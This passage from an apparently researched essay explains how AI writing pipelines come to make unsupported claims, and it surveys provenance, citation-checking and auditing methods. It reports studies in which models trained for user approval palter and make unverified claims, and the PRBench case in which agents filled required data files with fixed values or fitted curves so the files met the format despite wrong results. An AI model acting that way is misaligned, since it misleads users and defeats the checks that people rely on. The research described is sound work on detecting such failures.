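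They then counted the four forms of bullshit in Marketplace and two other benchmarks. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, and Political Neutrality covers rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories. All four forms became more common after training. The table gives the reported increases, apparently in percentage points.

| Form | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
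| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The effect is much smaller outside Marketplace. The trained models came from the same earlier project as the Marketplace scenarios, so they may have learned behavior that suits shopping and only partly transfers to other tasks. The labels are also not very reliable. Human annotators barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge that labelled the data matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time. The result for blank entries is more reliable, since the judge only had to classify the assistant's answer as yes, no or don't know.

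The before-and-after comparison covers two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, tuned for immediate user satisfaction. It shows that training for approval can cause unsupported claims, but a developer that also rewards accuracy might see a smaller effect or none. Prompts can also create the incentive. When Liang and colleagues prompted models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training. A pipeline would create a similar conflict if it asked a model to report on a trial and also to make the trial look good.

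Human preferences may not be the cause of vague writing, however. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models and model judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They took 100 questions, mostly about language technology, and wrote two answers to each, one of them deliberately vaguer. For example, a specific answer might say that exercise reduces a certain kind of fat and explain how, while the vague one might say that it helps with weight and supports health. Three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and they favoured the vague answers far more often than people did. Model judges also leaned towards the vague answers.

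Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape criticism because they are hard to prove false. Whatever the reason, a drafting model trained on a reward that favors vague statements could learn to write "has helped make the library more accessible" even if no human rater liked the sentence. This is an inference, because the study measured the graders' preferences but did not train a drafting model on them.

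### Noisy notes and missing notes

Cheng and colleagues ran a rare test of what happens when the notes get worse. Their business-report system, Mind2Report, normally checks retrieved material for factual support, freshness and adequate coverage, then condenses what passes into short evidence statements. In one ablation, they removed only the condensing step, so the system worked from raw web content. Its hallucination score rose from 6.12 to 13.55. The reports were almost the same length with and without this step, so length does not explain the difference.

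The score needs some care. Cheng and colleagues treat a report as a series of claims paired with sources and calculate

hallucination = 1 − (1/N) × Σ(aᵢ × vᵢ),

where N is the number of pairs, aᵢ is 1 if the source for claim i opens and 0 if it doesn't, and vᵢ is 1 if a model judge finds that the source supports the claim. They multiply the result by 100. A true claim with a dead link therefore counts as a hallucination. A claim with no citation forms no pair, so the score may leave out sentences like the one in the library report altogether.

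The ablation also tested noisy notes. Raw web pages contain more text than condensed evidence, and the model may have attached claims to the wrong page or picked up irrelevant material. The ablation did not test missing notes, as when the model has six good notes but none about impact.

The blank entries in Marketplace come closer to the library case. Even before approval training, removing one piece of information was enough to make unsupported answers common. Llama-3-8b asserted an answer in 37.7% of the scenarios where the information was missing. When the entry showed that the product had the feature, the model denied this only 3.7% of the time.

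Reports from full research agents fit this pattern. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, strategic content fabrication was the most common of the 14 failure modes, at 18.95% of all failures, and failure to gather enough outside information was second at 16.30%. The two tended to occur together. The OPPO team interprets this as poor retrieval leading to confident fabrication, which is plausible, but a hard subject or a weak model could cause both.

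Some systems also make missing information harder for the drafting model to detect. Mind2Report's note-taking prompt forbids entries such as "not mentioned" and specifies an empty list if a page has nothing relevant. If the search ends without filling a gap, the notes don't flag it for the drafting model.

### Length targets

A model may be asked for more words than its evidence can support. To measure how length affects accuracy, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. They split each answer into individual facts and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. For biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9%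 at 500.

The four-point drop understates the increase in unsupported facts, because longer biographies also contain more facts. If the number of facts is proportional to the word count, a 500-word biography has nearly nine times as many unsupported facts as a 100-word one. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of facts, so the exact percentages are less certain than the downward trend.

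The researchers tested three explanations for that trend. One was that early errors lead to later ones. They changed the date of birth in the opening sentences of biographies, such as one of Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the rest of the text barely changed. Another was that models lose accuracy as the preceding text grows, but a 200-word section on a person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether the section before it was short or long.

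The explanation that survived testing was that the model uses the facts it knows best first and then runs out of them. The researchers compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For example, precision rose from 82.49% to 85.35% when the text was split between early life and personal life.

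This closely resembles a report section with too little evidence, but GPT-4o had no source notes in these experiments. It was writing from memory and ran out of facts it could reliably recall, whereas a drafting model in a pipeline runs out of notes. Both probably then fall back on weaker material, though the size of the effect could differ. Generic praise also appears in short texts. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, already mentioned his commitment to justice and legal reform, and the 200-word version added that he had earned the respect of his peers.

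*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares short and long answers when the model has sources. Short answers had higher raw support scores, but a statistical adjustment for length removed their advantage. The adjustment makes sense for comparing two prompting methods fairly, but it is less helpful to an editor deciding how much text to request, because it removes the effect of length. Results also varied by dataset. On SQuAD, whose expected answers are short extracts from a passage, long answers contained more unsupported elaboration. These results are tentative because each group had only 50 answers.

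Asking for completeness is different from asking for length. Santillana changed a neutral prompt to request every fact the race data could support. Average precision across five models rose from 84% to 87%, so the request didn't encourage invention, perhaps because it tied the amount of text to the available data. Oddly, the models covered fewer of the relevant facts, with recall falling from 60% to 47%.

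An experiment that fixes the notes, varies the word count and measures support would settle the matter for pipelines. *DRBench Pro* (2026) comes close. It reran 24 deep research cases with a target of 1,200 words, but measured how much relevant knowledge the reports covered, not how many of their claims had support.

### Outlines and required formats

Each heading in an outline may create the same pressure, which would fit the synthesis hallucinations that Yu and colleagues counted. But they did not vary the required structures, so their study cannot show that those structures caused the hallucinations.

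A similar failure occurs outside prose. In *PRBench* (2026), AI agents had to reproduce the results of physics papers and deliver data files in a set format. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors, and then filled the files with fixed values or hand-fitted curves. The files met the format requirements, but the data for several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. The agents had a required output and no results to put in it, like a drafting model with an "Impact" heading and no notes. The researchers think the agents may also have drifted from their original instructions over a long task, so the format was probably not the only cause.

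Mind2Report's ablation complicates the case against outlines. Removing the outline raised the hallucination score from 6.12 to 12.80, almost as much as removing the condensed evidence did. But besides listing headings, this system's outline directs the searches, links each piece of evidence to a section and changes as evidence comes in. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a fixed list of headings drawn up before any searching.

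The same ablation shows that shorter reports aren't automatically safer. When the system no longer wrote section by section, its reports shrank to about a quarter of their former length and the hallucination score rose to 19.80, the worst result in the test. Losing the link between each section and its evidence can do more harm than a length target.

Style instructions can also require content. Mind2Report's writing prompt limits the model to facts from its reference materials, but it also calls for analysis of causes and trends, and suggests that explanations move from a phenomenon to its cause, mechanism, impact and conclusion. For the library trial, the notes could supply the phenomenon, but the prompt would still encourage the model to add a sentence about impact. Cheng and colleagues did not test the prompt without that suggestion, though doing so would be an easy way to find out how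 much the template contributes to elaboration.

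## Keeping each claim attached to its source

If every claim in a draft had to link to the note behind it, the library report's impact sentence would stand out because it would have no link. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and how it changed before the final text. Most pipelines already keep part of this record in a log of what their agents did. A log entry might read "drafting model received notes 1 to 6, wrote section 'Impact'". That is accurate, but it doesn't show which note supports the impact sentence, or that none does. To show this, the pipeline needs an entry for each claim, such as "claim: branches stay open until midnight; passage: note 2; relation: supports".

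### The W3C standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for provenance called PROV. *PROV-DM* (2013) builds the format from entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organization or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

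In PROV terms, the library pipeline's six notes and draft are entities, drafting is an activity and the drafting model is an agent. A PROV record would show that the drafting activity used the notes and generated the draft, and that the model was responsible. The record would be accurate even if the draft contained an unsupported impact sentence.

PROV also has a stronger relation, derivation, for when one entity influenced the making of another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while working, but the painting does not derive from it. The standard doesn't specify when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide. Even a correct derivation doesn't establish that the source supports the claim. Note 2 probably influenced the impact sentence, since the longer hours come from it, so recording a derivation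 would be defensible. But the longer hours don't show that anyone benefited.

According to the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, a PROV record captures somebody's account of what happened. Two people can make conflicting statements about the same thing, and both statements are valid PROV. If a drafting model fills in its own provenance, the record is the model's account of its sources, and somebody still has to check it.

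PROV is more useful for finding where a fault arose. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She uses the provenance record to trace the chart back to the government dataset behind it, the step that grouped the data by region, and Derek, who carried out that step and drew the chart. She still has to compare the chart with the data herself to check for the error.

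### Four measures of auditability

Rasheed and colleagues propose a record that includes support. Rasheed and colleagues connect sources, reasoning steps and claims in a graph, and label each connection as "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" connection also has a strength between 0 and 1. They use the graph to define four measures, which they call the Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR) standard:

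provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose source entails the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between sources

audit effort = average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

Suppose the library draft makes nine claims. Seven come from the notes: the start date, the hours, the participation of each of the two branches, the budget, the librarian's opinion and the residents' complaint. The other two are that access improved and that those who benefited had varied schedules. If each of the seven cites its note and the other two cite nothing, coverage is 7/9 (78%) and soundness is 7/7 (100%).

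Suppose an editing model then attaches note 2 to both uncited claims. Coverage rises to 9/9, or 100%, and soundness falls to 7/9, or 78%. A publisher that tracked only coverage would see an improvement, although the report has become more misleading. Measuring soundness would reveal the problem, provided that somebody can reliably judge whether a source entails a claim, which the next section discusses.

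The other definitions have some awkward cases. Soundness scores each citation separately, so a claim that needs two notes, such as Riverside's closing time on Tuesdays, can fail twice. The library notes contain no conflicting statements, so their contradiction transparency is 0/0, which is undefined. For audit effort, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as a quick substitute for timing an expert. That count would be lowest for a claim with no path, which may take the longest to check because the expert has to read every note.

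Coverage and soundness are also easy to confuse. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their measures with an invented answer that makes three claims and scores 0.25 for soundness. In their figure, they explain the score as one valid citation out of four, which fits the formula. In their text, they explain it as one claim out of four with a complete path, which describes coverage and miscounts the claims.

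### Passing claims through five agents

A record might also change what models write, since an agent may be less likely to embellish a claim marked "not enough evidence". Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with claims from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 statements that people checked against Wikipedia. They used only claims labeled "NOT ENOUGH INFO", which the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

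Each claim passed through five agents in a row. Each agent was a single model call with no memory of earlier calls, and its task was to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one. No agent received new evidence. The five models were all small and open: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters each), Mistral 7B Instruct (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). In some runs, one model filled all five positions, and Cao and Dou combined the results for the five models. In others, the claim went through Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order.

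Both arrangements ran in two conditions. In the text-only condition, each agent saw only the previous agent's summary. In the other, a structured record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history accompanied it.

Their main measure of added material is unsupported detail accretion (UDA):

UDA = unsupported factual units in the output ÷ max(factual units in the output, 1)

Software splits the output into units at sentence ends, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. An entailment model then compares each unit with the original claim and any available evidence. If neither entails the unit with a probability of at least 0.5, the unit counts as unsupported. Suppose the original claim is "The trial has helped shift workers", there is no evidence, and an agent writes "The trial has helped shift workers, and evening visits have doubled." The second of the two units is unsupported,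 so the output's UDA is 1/2. The first doesn't count as unsupported because the original claim entails it. UDA measures only what agents add, so an unsupported claim passed on unchanged scores 0.

| Condition | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, text only | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.311 |
| One model, with record | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
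| Mixed sequence, text only | 0.060 | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.466 | 0.590 |
| Mixed sequence, with record | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

When one model filled every position, the first agent alone brought UDA to two-thirds of its final level, so even a short chain can produce unsupported detail. In the mixed sequence, the largest jump came at stage 4, where Mistral took over. By stage 5, only 31% of the text-only outputs in that sequence still meant the same as the original claim, and 21% contradicted it. With the record, 96% kept the original meaning. Cao and Dou point out that because the order was fixed, a model's effect can't be separated from that of its position. For the same reason, the results don't show that mixing models is worse in general.

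The provenance information may not explain all of the very large differences between the two conditions. Text-only agents replied in prose, while agents with the record returned JSON, a structured data format, with a separate field for the claim. A model that receives a claim in one field and must return it in another may copy it. That seems to have happened in the mixed sequence, where every output from the first three agents matched the original in meaning and the average semantic distance rounded to zero. A third condition with the same format but no support status would have shown how much the format contributed. Cao and Dou leave tests of the separate components to future work.

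The word "verified" in the prompt also complicates the comparison. Every agent saw it, and none had anything to verify the claim with. In the text-only condition, it may have encouraged agents to add confirmations or corrections from memory. Agents with the record also saw a status that contradicted it, so the word could have widened the gap between conditions even though it appeared in both. The measure may have widened the gap further. If a text-only agent wrote "No source confirms this", the sentence would probably count as an unsupported addition, because the original claim doesn't entail it. An agent with the record had a status field for that information.

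The task was also easier than drafting, because an agent that passes on only one claim can do well by copying it, whereas a drafting model has to turn many notes into connected prose. The reductions are therefore probably close to the best a record could achieve in a real pipeline.

The models did not always preserve the record. Mistral returned complete provenance in 64.6% of its outputs in the mixed sequence. Granite, which came next, did so in 99.9%, but the check compared its output with the record it had just received, not with the whole history. It would be safer for ordinary code to carry the record between agents, so that no model has to reproduce it.

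Cao and Dou's framework does not verify or block claims, so even a perfect record does not remove an unsupported one. In the library pipeline, the impact sentence would reach the editor with fewer embellishments and a label showing that it lacked evidence, but the editor would still have to act on the label.

### Selecting passages before writing

A pipeline can also choose the evidence first and write only what the evidence allows. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

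1. A model copies relevant passages from the source documents, and code discards any passage that it can't find there.
2. The model sorts the passages into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the planned text.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text flows.

Each group of passages then serves as the citation for its sentence. In the library pipeline, the first step should find no passages for "Impact", so there would be no group and no sentence. The method would still fail if the model selected the librarian's remark as evidence of impact.

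Slobodkin and colleagues compared this approach with one in which a model writes the text and cites whole documents as it goes. Both approaches used an early version of Google's Gemini. Human annotators judged whether each sentence's citation fully supported it, and the researchers timed them.

| Task | Method | Sentences with full support | Checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | Passages first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
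| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summarizing | Passages first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summarizing | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

The saving in time is clear, but the effect on support depends on the task. This is partly because a short passage is less likely to support a given sentence than a whole document, which has many more paragraphs where support could appear. Whole-document citation also left 27% of sentences in the question-answering task uncited, while the passages-first method left none.

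The writing step added details not in the selected passages. Annotators found 109 sentences without full support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the details missing from the passages often came from the same source sentence or the one next to it. The model could add them because its input still included the text around each passage. The version that annotators tested also planned and wrote in a single call, then smoothed the sentences together, so it was less strict than the three-step design.

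Hiding the text around a passage would help the model stick to its evidence, but the passage often doesn't make sense without it. A writer can't use "It stays open until midnight" without knowing what "it" refers to. If "it" is a branch, a note-taking step can add the branch's name in brackets, although the model might add the wrong name.

### Citations and quotations that code can check

Some commercial interfaces now return the location of the evidence with the answer. Anthropic's *Citations* describes an interface that splits documents into sentences and returns Claude's answer in blocks of text, each of which can include a list of citations. For a plain text document, a citation gives the start and end positions of the cited characters. A developer can also supply each source note as a separate block, and the citations then identify the notes by number. AWS's *DocumentCharLocation* describes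 citations by character position in Amazon's Bedrock service.

The interface extracts the cited text from the document, so Anthropic guarantees that citations are valid pointers to it. That rules out invented references, but some statements may still have no citation. Anthropic therefore advises developers who extract data fields to check that each field has one. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few citations or none, which is a drawback for pipelines whose agents exchange structured records. The model also reads each document's title and an optional "context" field but can't cite either, so information from them can enter an answer without a citation.

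A pipeline could list all the uncited blocks for an editor. The list might well include the library's impact sentence, but it would also include plenty of harmless text. In one of Anthropic's examples, the words "According to the document" form an uncited block.

Quotations allow a stricter check, because a string of words either appears in the source or it doesn't. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in a system that writes step-by-step guidance for Airbnb's customer support staff. The agent reads a support case, searches the company's internal articles, drafts guidance and extracts up to 15 quotations as evidence. Before the output is saved, ordinary code looks for each quotation in the article it cites, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation characters. If any quotation is missing, the code rejects the output.

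In a test on 132 real cases, all 1,769 quotations in the saved outputs passed. The developers did not log rejections, so it isn't known how often the model, Claude Opus 4.7, misquoted an article and had to try again.

The check covers the quotations but not the guidance. A model judge rated the guidance equivalent to a human-approved version in 131 of the 132 cases (99.2%), but the quotations were enough to reconstruct the approved guidance in only 110 (83.3%). Bako and colleagues inspected the 22 cases where the quotations were not enough. Usually, the approved guidance relied on a step that experienced staff knew but no article contained. In their invented example, staff use an email channel when a file upload fails. They also acknowledge that some of the matching guidance may have been reasonable generic advice. A drafting model's output can therefore include a step that has no source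 and still pass the check if its quotations are exact.

An exact quotation can also mislead. The words "somewhere quiet to sit at ten at night" appear in note 5, but without the librarian's "ought to have" in front of them, they sound like a description of what the trial provided.

### Tracing a claim back through the pipeline

When a published claim turns out to have no support, a developer needs to know which stage introduced it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a Microsoft method that starts with the finished text and works backwards. It requires the pipeline to save all its intermediate outputs. Each piece of text becomes a point in a graph, with an arrow from every input to the output that a model or program made from it. The graph is close to what a PROV record contains, but VeriTrail adds a judgement about support at each step back.

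For each claim in the final text, the method works as follows:

1. A model reads the material that fed directly into the final text and selects the sentences that strongly imply the claim is true or false. It returns their identification numbers, and code discards any number that doesn't exist.
2. The model judges whether the selected evidence fully supports the claim.
3. If it does, the search moves back to the inputs behind the selected sentences. If it doesn't, the search moves back to the inputs behind everything the model has just read, in case it overlooked something.
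4. The process repeats until it reaches the original sources or until the claim has failed q times in a row, where q is a number the developer sets.

VeriTrail works backward from the final output and places the error at the last stage where the claim still has support. Suppose the library pipeline turns pages into notes, notes into a draft and the draft into an edited report. The impact sentence is in the draft, and the editor kept it, but the notes don't support it, so the drafting stage must have introduced it. If an agent had instead written "late opening helps shift workers" in a note with no basis in the page, VeriTrail would place the error at note-taking.

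The value of q matters when the notes omit something from the source. In the earlier example, a council notice reported 4,000 evening visits, but the note kept only the start date. With q set to 1, the search would stop at the notes and reject a sentence about thousands of evening visits. A higher q would let the search continue to the notice and accept the sentence, and the intermediate verdicts would show the editor that the evidence was missing from the notes.

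Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on summaries of 22 books and on answers based on 1,479 news articles. They extracted 734 claims from the summaries and 560 from the answers, and compared VeriTrail's verdicts with human labels. VeriTrail ran on GPT-4o. For comparison, they gave the sources directly to GPT-4.1 Mini, although only about 80% of the news articles fitted into its context window.

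| Method | Unsupported claims caught (books) | Unsupported claims caught (news) | Correct flags (books) | Correct flags (news) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 86.5% | 89.8% | 44.1% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 70.8% | 55.9% | 75.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the sources | 17.7% | 29.1% | 68.0% | 60.7% |

With q at 1, VeriTrail caught almost nine in ten unsupported claims, but about half of its flags were false alarms. With q at 3, most flags were correct, but it missed 29% of the unsupported claims about books and 44% of those about news. An editor with time to check every flag would probably prefer q at 1. Some misses came from the checker filling a gap with a plausible inference. For example, it marked as supported a claim that a character named Harry was another character's husband, because she was eager to be reunited with him.

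Most of the errors that VeriTrail located entered before the final stage, which accounted for 32% of them in the book summaries and 22% in the news answers. This suggests that improving only the final writing model would leave most of the errors in place. But each configuration contributed only 24 or 32 claims on average, and neither process was a research pipeline that drafted from an outline. Metropolitansky and Larson also found that different configurations mostly traced errors to the same stages, but this agreement doesn't prove that those stages were the right ones.

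### Agents that audit the record

VeriTrail follows a fixed route through the saved outputs, but an audit agent can decide where to look. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a scientific research system that saves every query, result and code version as a structured series of checkpoints. Separate audit agents read these checkpoints and answer a scientist's questions about them, such as which analysis a claim is based on.

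To test the auditing, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol then had to identify the altered claims and cite evidence from the record. Its F1 was 0.965, where 1 means it found every altered claim and raised no false alarms. When the auditor had only the report, its F1 dropped to 0.268.

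This comparison is good evidence for keeping the record, because the auditor was the same and only the material available to it changed. Even a strong model did poorly at finding the altered claims when it read only the report.

How the record was organized also mattered. Auditors did less well with records from two other systems, an AI scientist called Kosmos and a general coding agent. In one Kosmos report, Queen and colleagues had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was not in the summary but in another file it pointed to. In a report from the coding agent, the researchers had removed a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion; the evidence was in the record but spread across several experiments.

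In a smaller test, eight people had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a generated paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. In the group with the audit agent, 14 of the 33 reported findings matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. Each group had only four people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The test also can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the checkpoints, because the same group had both. Some of the remaining findings may be real errors that the researchers hadn't planted.

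Queen and colleagues caution that their tests measure how well auditors find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct. We also learn little from the tests about evidence-free elaboration, because an auditor can catch an inflated figure by finding the true one, but the library's impact sentence has no true version.

### Complete records and weak sources

A complete record can still attach a claim to a poor source. Suppose the library newsletter had also announced that "late opening has transformed life for shift workers". The pipeline saves this as note 7, and the drafting model cites it for a claim that the trial has helped shift workers. The quotation is exact and the source entails the claim, so if the report's other claims also pass, it scores 100% for both coverage and soundness, even though its only evidence of impact is the library's praise for its own trial.

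The objection is correct that none of these methods can make a source reliable, and they also can't supply evidence that the search never collected. But the record shows an editor that the claim comes from a newsletter, so the editor can attribute it to the library, look for independent evidence or cut it. Without the record, the editor sees a confident sentence and has no reason to question its source.

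PROV is more helpful here than it was for judging support, because its agents show who was responsible for a source. W3C notes that people may trust data from a respected independent organization more than data from a lobby group. PROV can also record that one source was derived from another. If the local newspaper had copied its story from the newsletter, citing both would look like independent confirmation, but that record would show they were one source.

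Rasheed and colleagues want their graph to record the reliability of each source as well as the strength of its support. But their soundness formula counts only entailment, so a report that relied entirely on press releases could get a perfect score. A publisher would need a separate rule about which sources are acceptable for which claims. For example, the library's newsletter is an acceptable source for the opening hours, but not for whether the trial worked.

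## Testing whether a cited source supports a claim

Linking the library report's impact sentence to note 2 is useful only if somebody checks whether note 2 supports it. Under the usual standard, Rashkin and colleagues' Attributable to Identified Sources, a sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The library website gives only the hours, so by this test it supports "participating branches stay open until midnight" but not "the longer hours have helped residents with varied schedules".

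A sentence can be tested against a source only if its meaning is clear by itself. "He was 25 years old" is unclear about who and when, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still unclear about when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" can be tested. A source that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this sentence even if it doesn't state his age, because a reader can calculate it from the two dates.

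Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to fail any text that changed even a small detail or left out important context. But annotators did not judge whether the source was correct or trustworthy, so text that accurately repeated a newsletter's praise for its own trial could pass.

### From a report to a list of verdicts

Checkers generally apply the standard in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences or smaller claims, and set aside any that need no source, such as "We now turn to the opening hours".
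2. Make each claim stand alone. "It stays open until midnight" becomes "The Riverside branch stays open until midnight".
3. Find the passage that the citation points to.
4. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.

The details of each step can change the score. At step 1, if half of a sentence has no support, a checker that works on whole sentences fails all of it, while one that works on individual claims passes the supported half. At step 2, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether a sentence was clear before showing them the source, because annotators who had already seen the source tended to use it to fill in whatever the sentence left out.

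Step 3 is hard because web pages change or sit behind paywalls. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) could not retrieve about 15% of the pages in its audit of AI search tools and left them out of its calculations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by checking reports against the text that each research system had saved during its run. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models copy a short quotation for every claim and showed the judge only the quotation.

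At step 4, some checkers give a yes or no, and others allow a middle verdict. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) uses three labels, which are full support, partial support and no support.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned these verdicts into two widely used scores. Their benchmark, ALCE, defines them as follows:

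citation recall = sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that earn credit ÷ all citations

A citation gets credit if all the passages cited for a sentence together support it and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it.

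Here are the scores for four sentences from the library report:

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Credit for each citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Riverside stays open until midnight on Tuesdays" | Notes 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| "The council set aside £240,000 for staff and security" | Note 4 | 1 | 1 |
| "The longer hours have helped residents with varied schedules" | Note 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "A residents' group complained about late noise" | Nothing | 0 | None to score |

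Recall is 2/4 (50%) and precision is 3/5 (60%). In the first sentence, the hours (note 2) and the list of branches (note 3) both count, because both are needed to support the sentence. The start date (note 1) adds no support.

The last two sentences both score 0 for recall but need different repairs. The noise sentence needs only a link to note 6, while no note could support the impact sentence. If an editor deletes the bad citation from the impact sentence, precision rises to 3/4 (75%), but recall stays at 50% and the unsupported claim remains in the report.

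ALCE's precision score also handles partial support badly, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the Riverside sentence cited a second page listing the branches. Neither list gives the hours, so neither supports the whole sentence by itself, and either could be removed as long as the other stayed. Both would therefore count as irrelevant, even though the sentence needs one of them.

Other researchers use the same terms differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose precision score accepts citations that only partly support a claim and gives half credit, at the judge's discretion, when only a source's title is available. DeepResearch Bench, which Yu and colleagues used, reports "citation accuracy", the percentage of citations that are correctly supported. Scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared just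 because they have the same name.

### Entailment models, model judges and human readers

ALCE's checker is an entailment model called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. Much smaller models may be good enough. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that compact checkers such as MiniCheck match large-model judges at a much lower cost.

Human judgment remains the standard for deciding whether a source supports a claim, but it is slow. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about 10 minutes per sentence because they had to search everything an agent had read. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues ran about 80,000 support checks, which would have taken a person more than 1,300 hours even at a minute each.

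*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three model judges with human annotators. The table includes its results alongside those of the other studies. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | Checker | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
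| Gao and colleagues | TRUE | Kappa 0.70 for recall, 0.53 for precision | Not given |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correlation 0.62 | Not given |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Three model judges | 80% to 95% of claims | 88% of claims |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.71 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kappa 0.81 and 0.86 | Kappa 0.85 |

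Zhang and colleagues' figures are high partly because their judge had an easier task, comparing one sentence with a few short quotations. Both of their annotators also co-wrote the paper. Hirsch and colleagues' judge had to search all of an agent's inputs and then choose among six labels, and people doing the same task also agreed less often.

Each kind of checker has typical errors. TRUE can't recognize partial support, so it gives lower precision scores than people do. Model judges differ in strictness. In the multimodal search study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and agreed least with both annotators. Replacing the judge could therefore change a system's score.

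Human readers differ in what they know. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a claim about the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, whose source lists the running times of three films. To accept the claim, a reader has to add the times and know that the films make up the trilogy.

A checker also becomes less reliable as a measure once a pipeline uses it to choose drafts. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one that an automatic checker scored highest for recall. On one dataset, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% as measured by the checker, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% as judged by people. A developer who selects drafts this way should measure the result with a different checker or with human judges.

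### Sources that support a claim and sources the model used

A source can support a claim that the model did not take from it. Suppose the model that recalled Riverside's 1974 opening date from training then cites a page that happens to confirm it. The citation passes every test above. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) would call it correct but unfaithful. The paper uses "post-rationalization" for citing a source without relying on it, and reports that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

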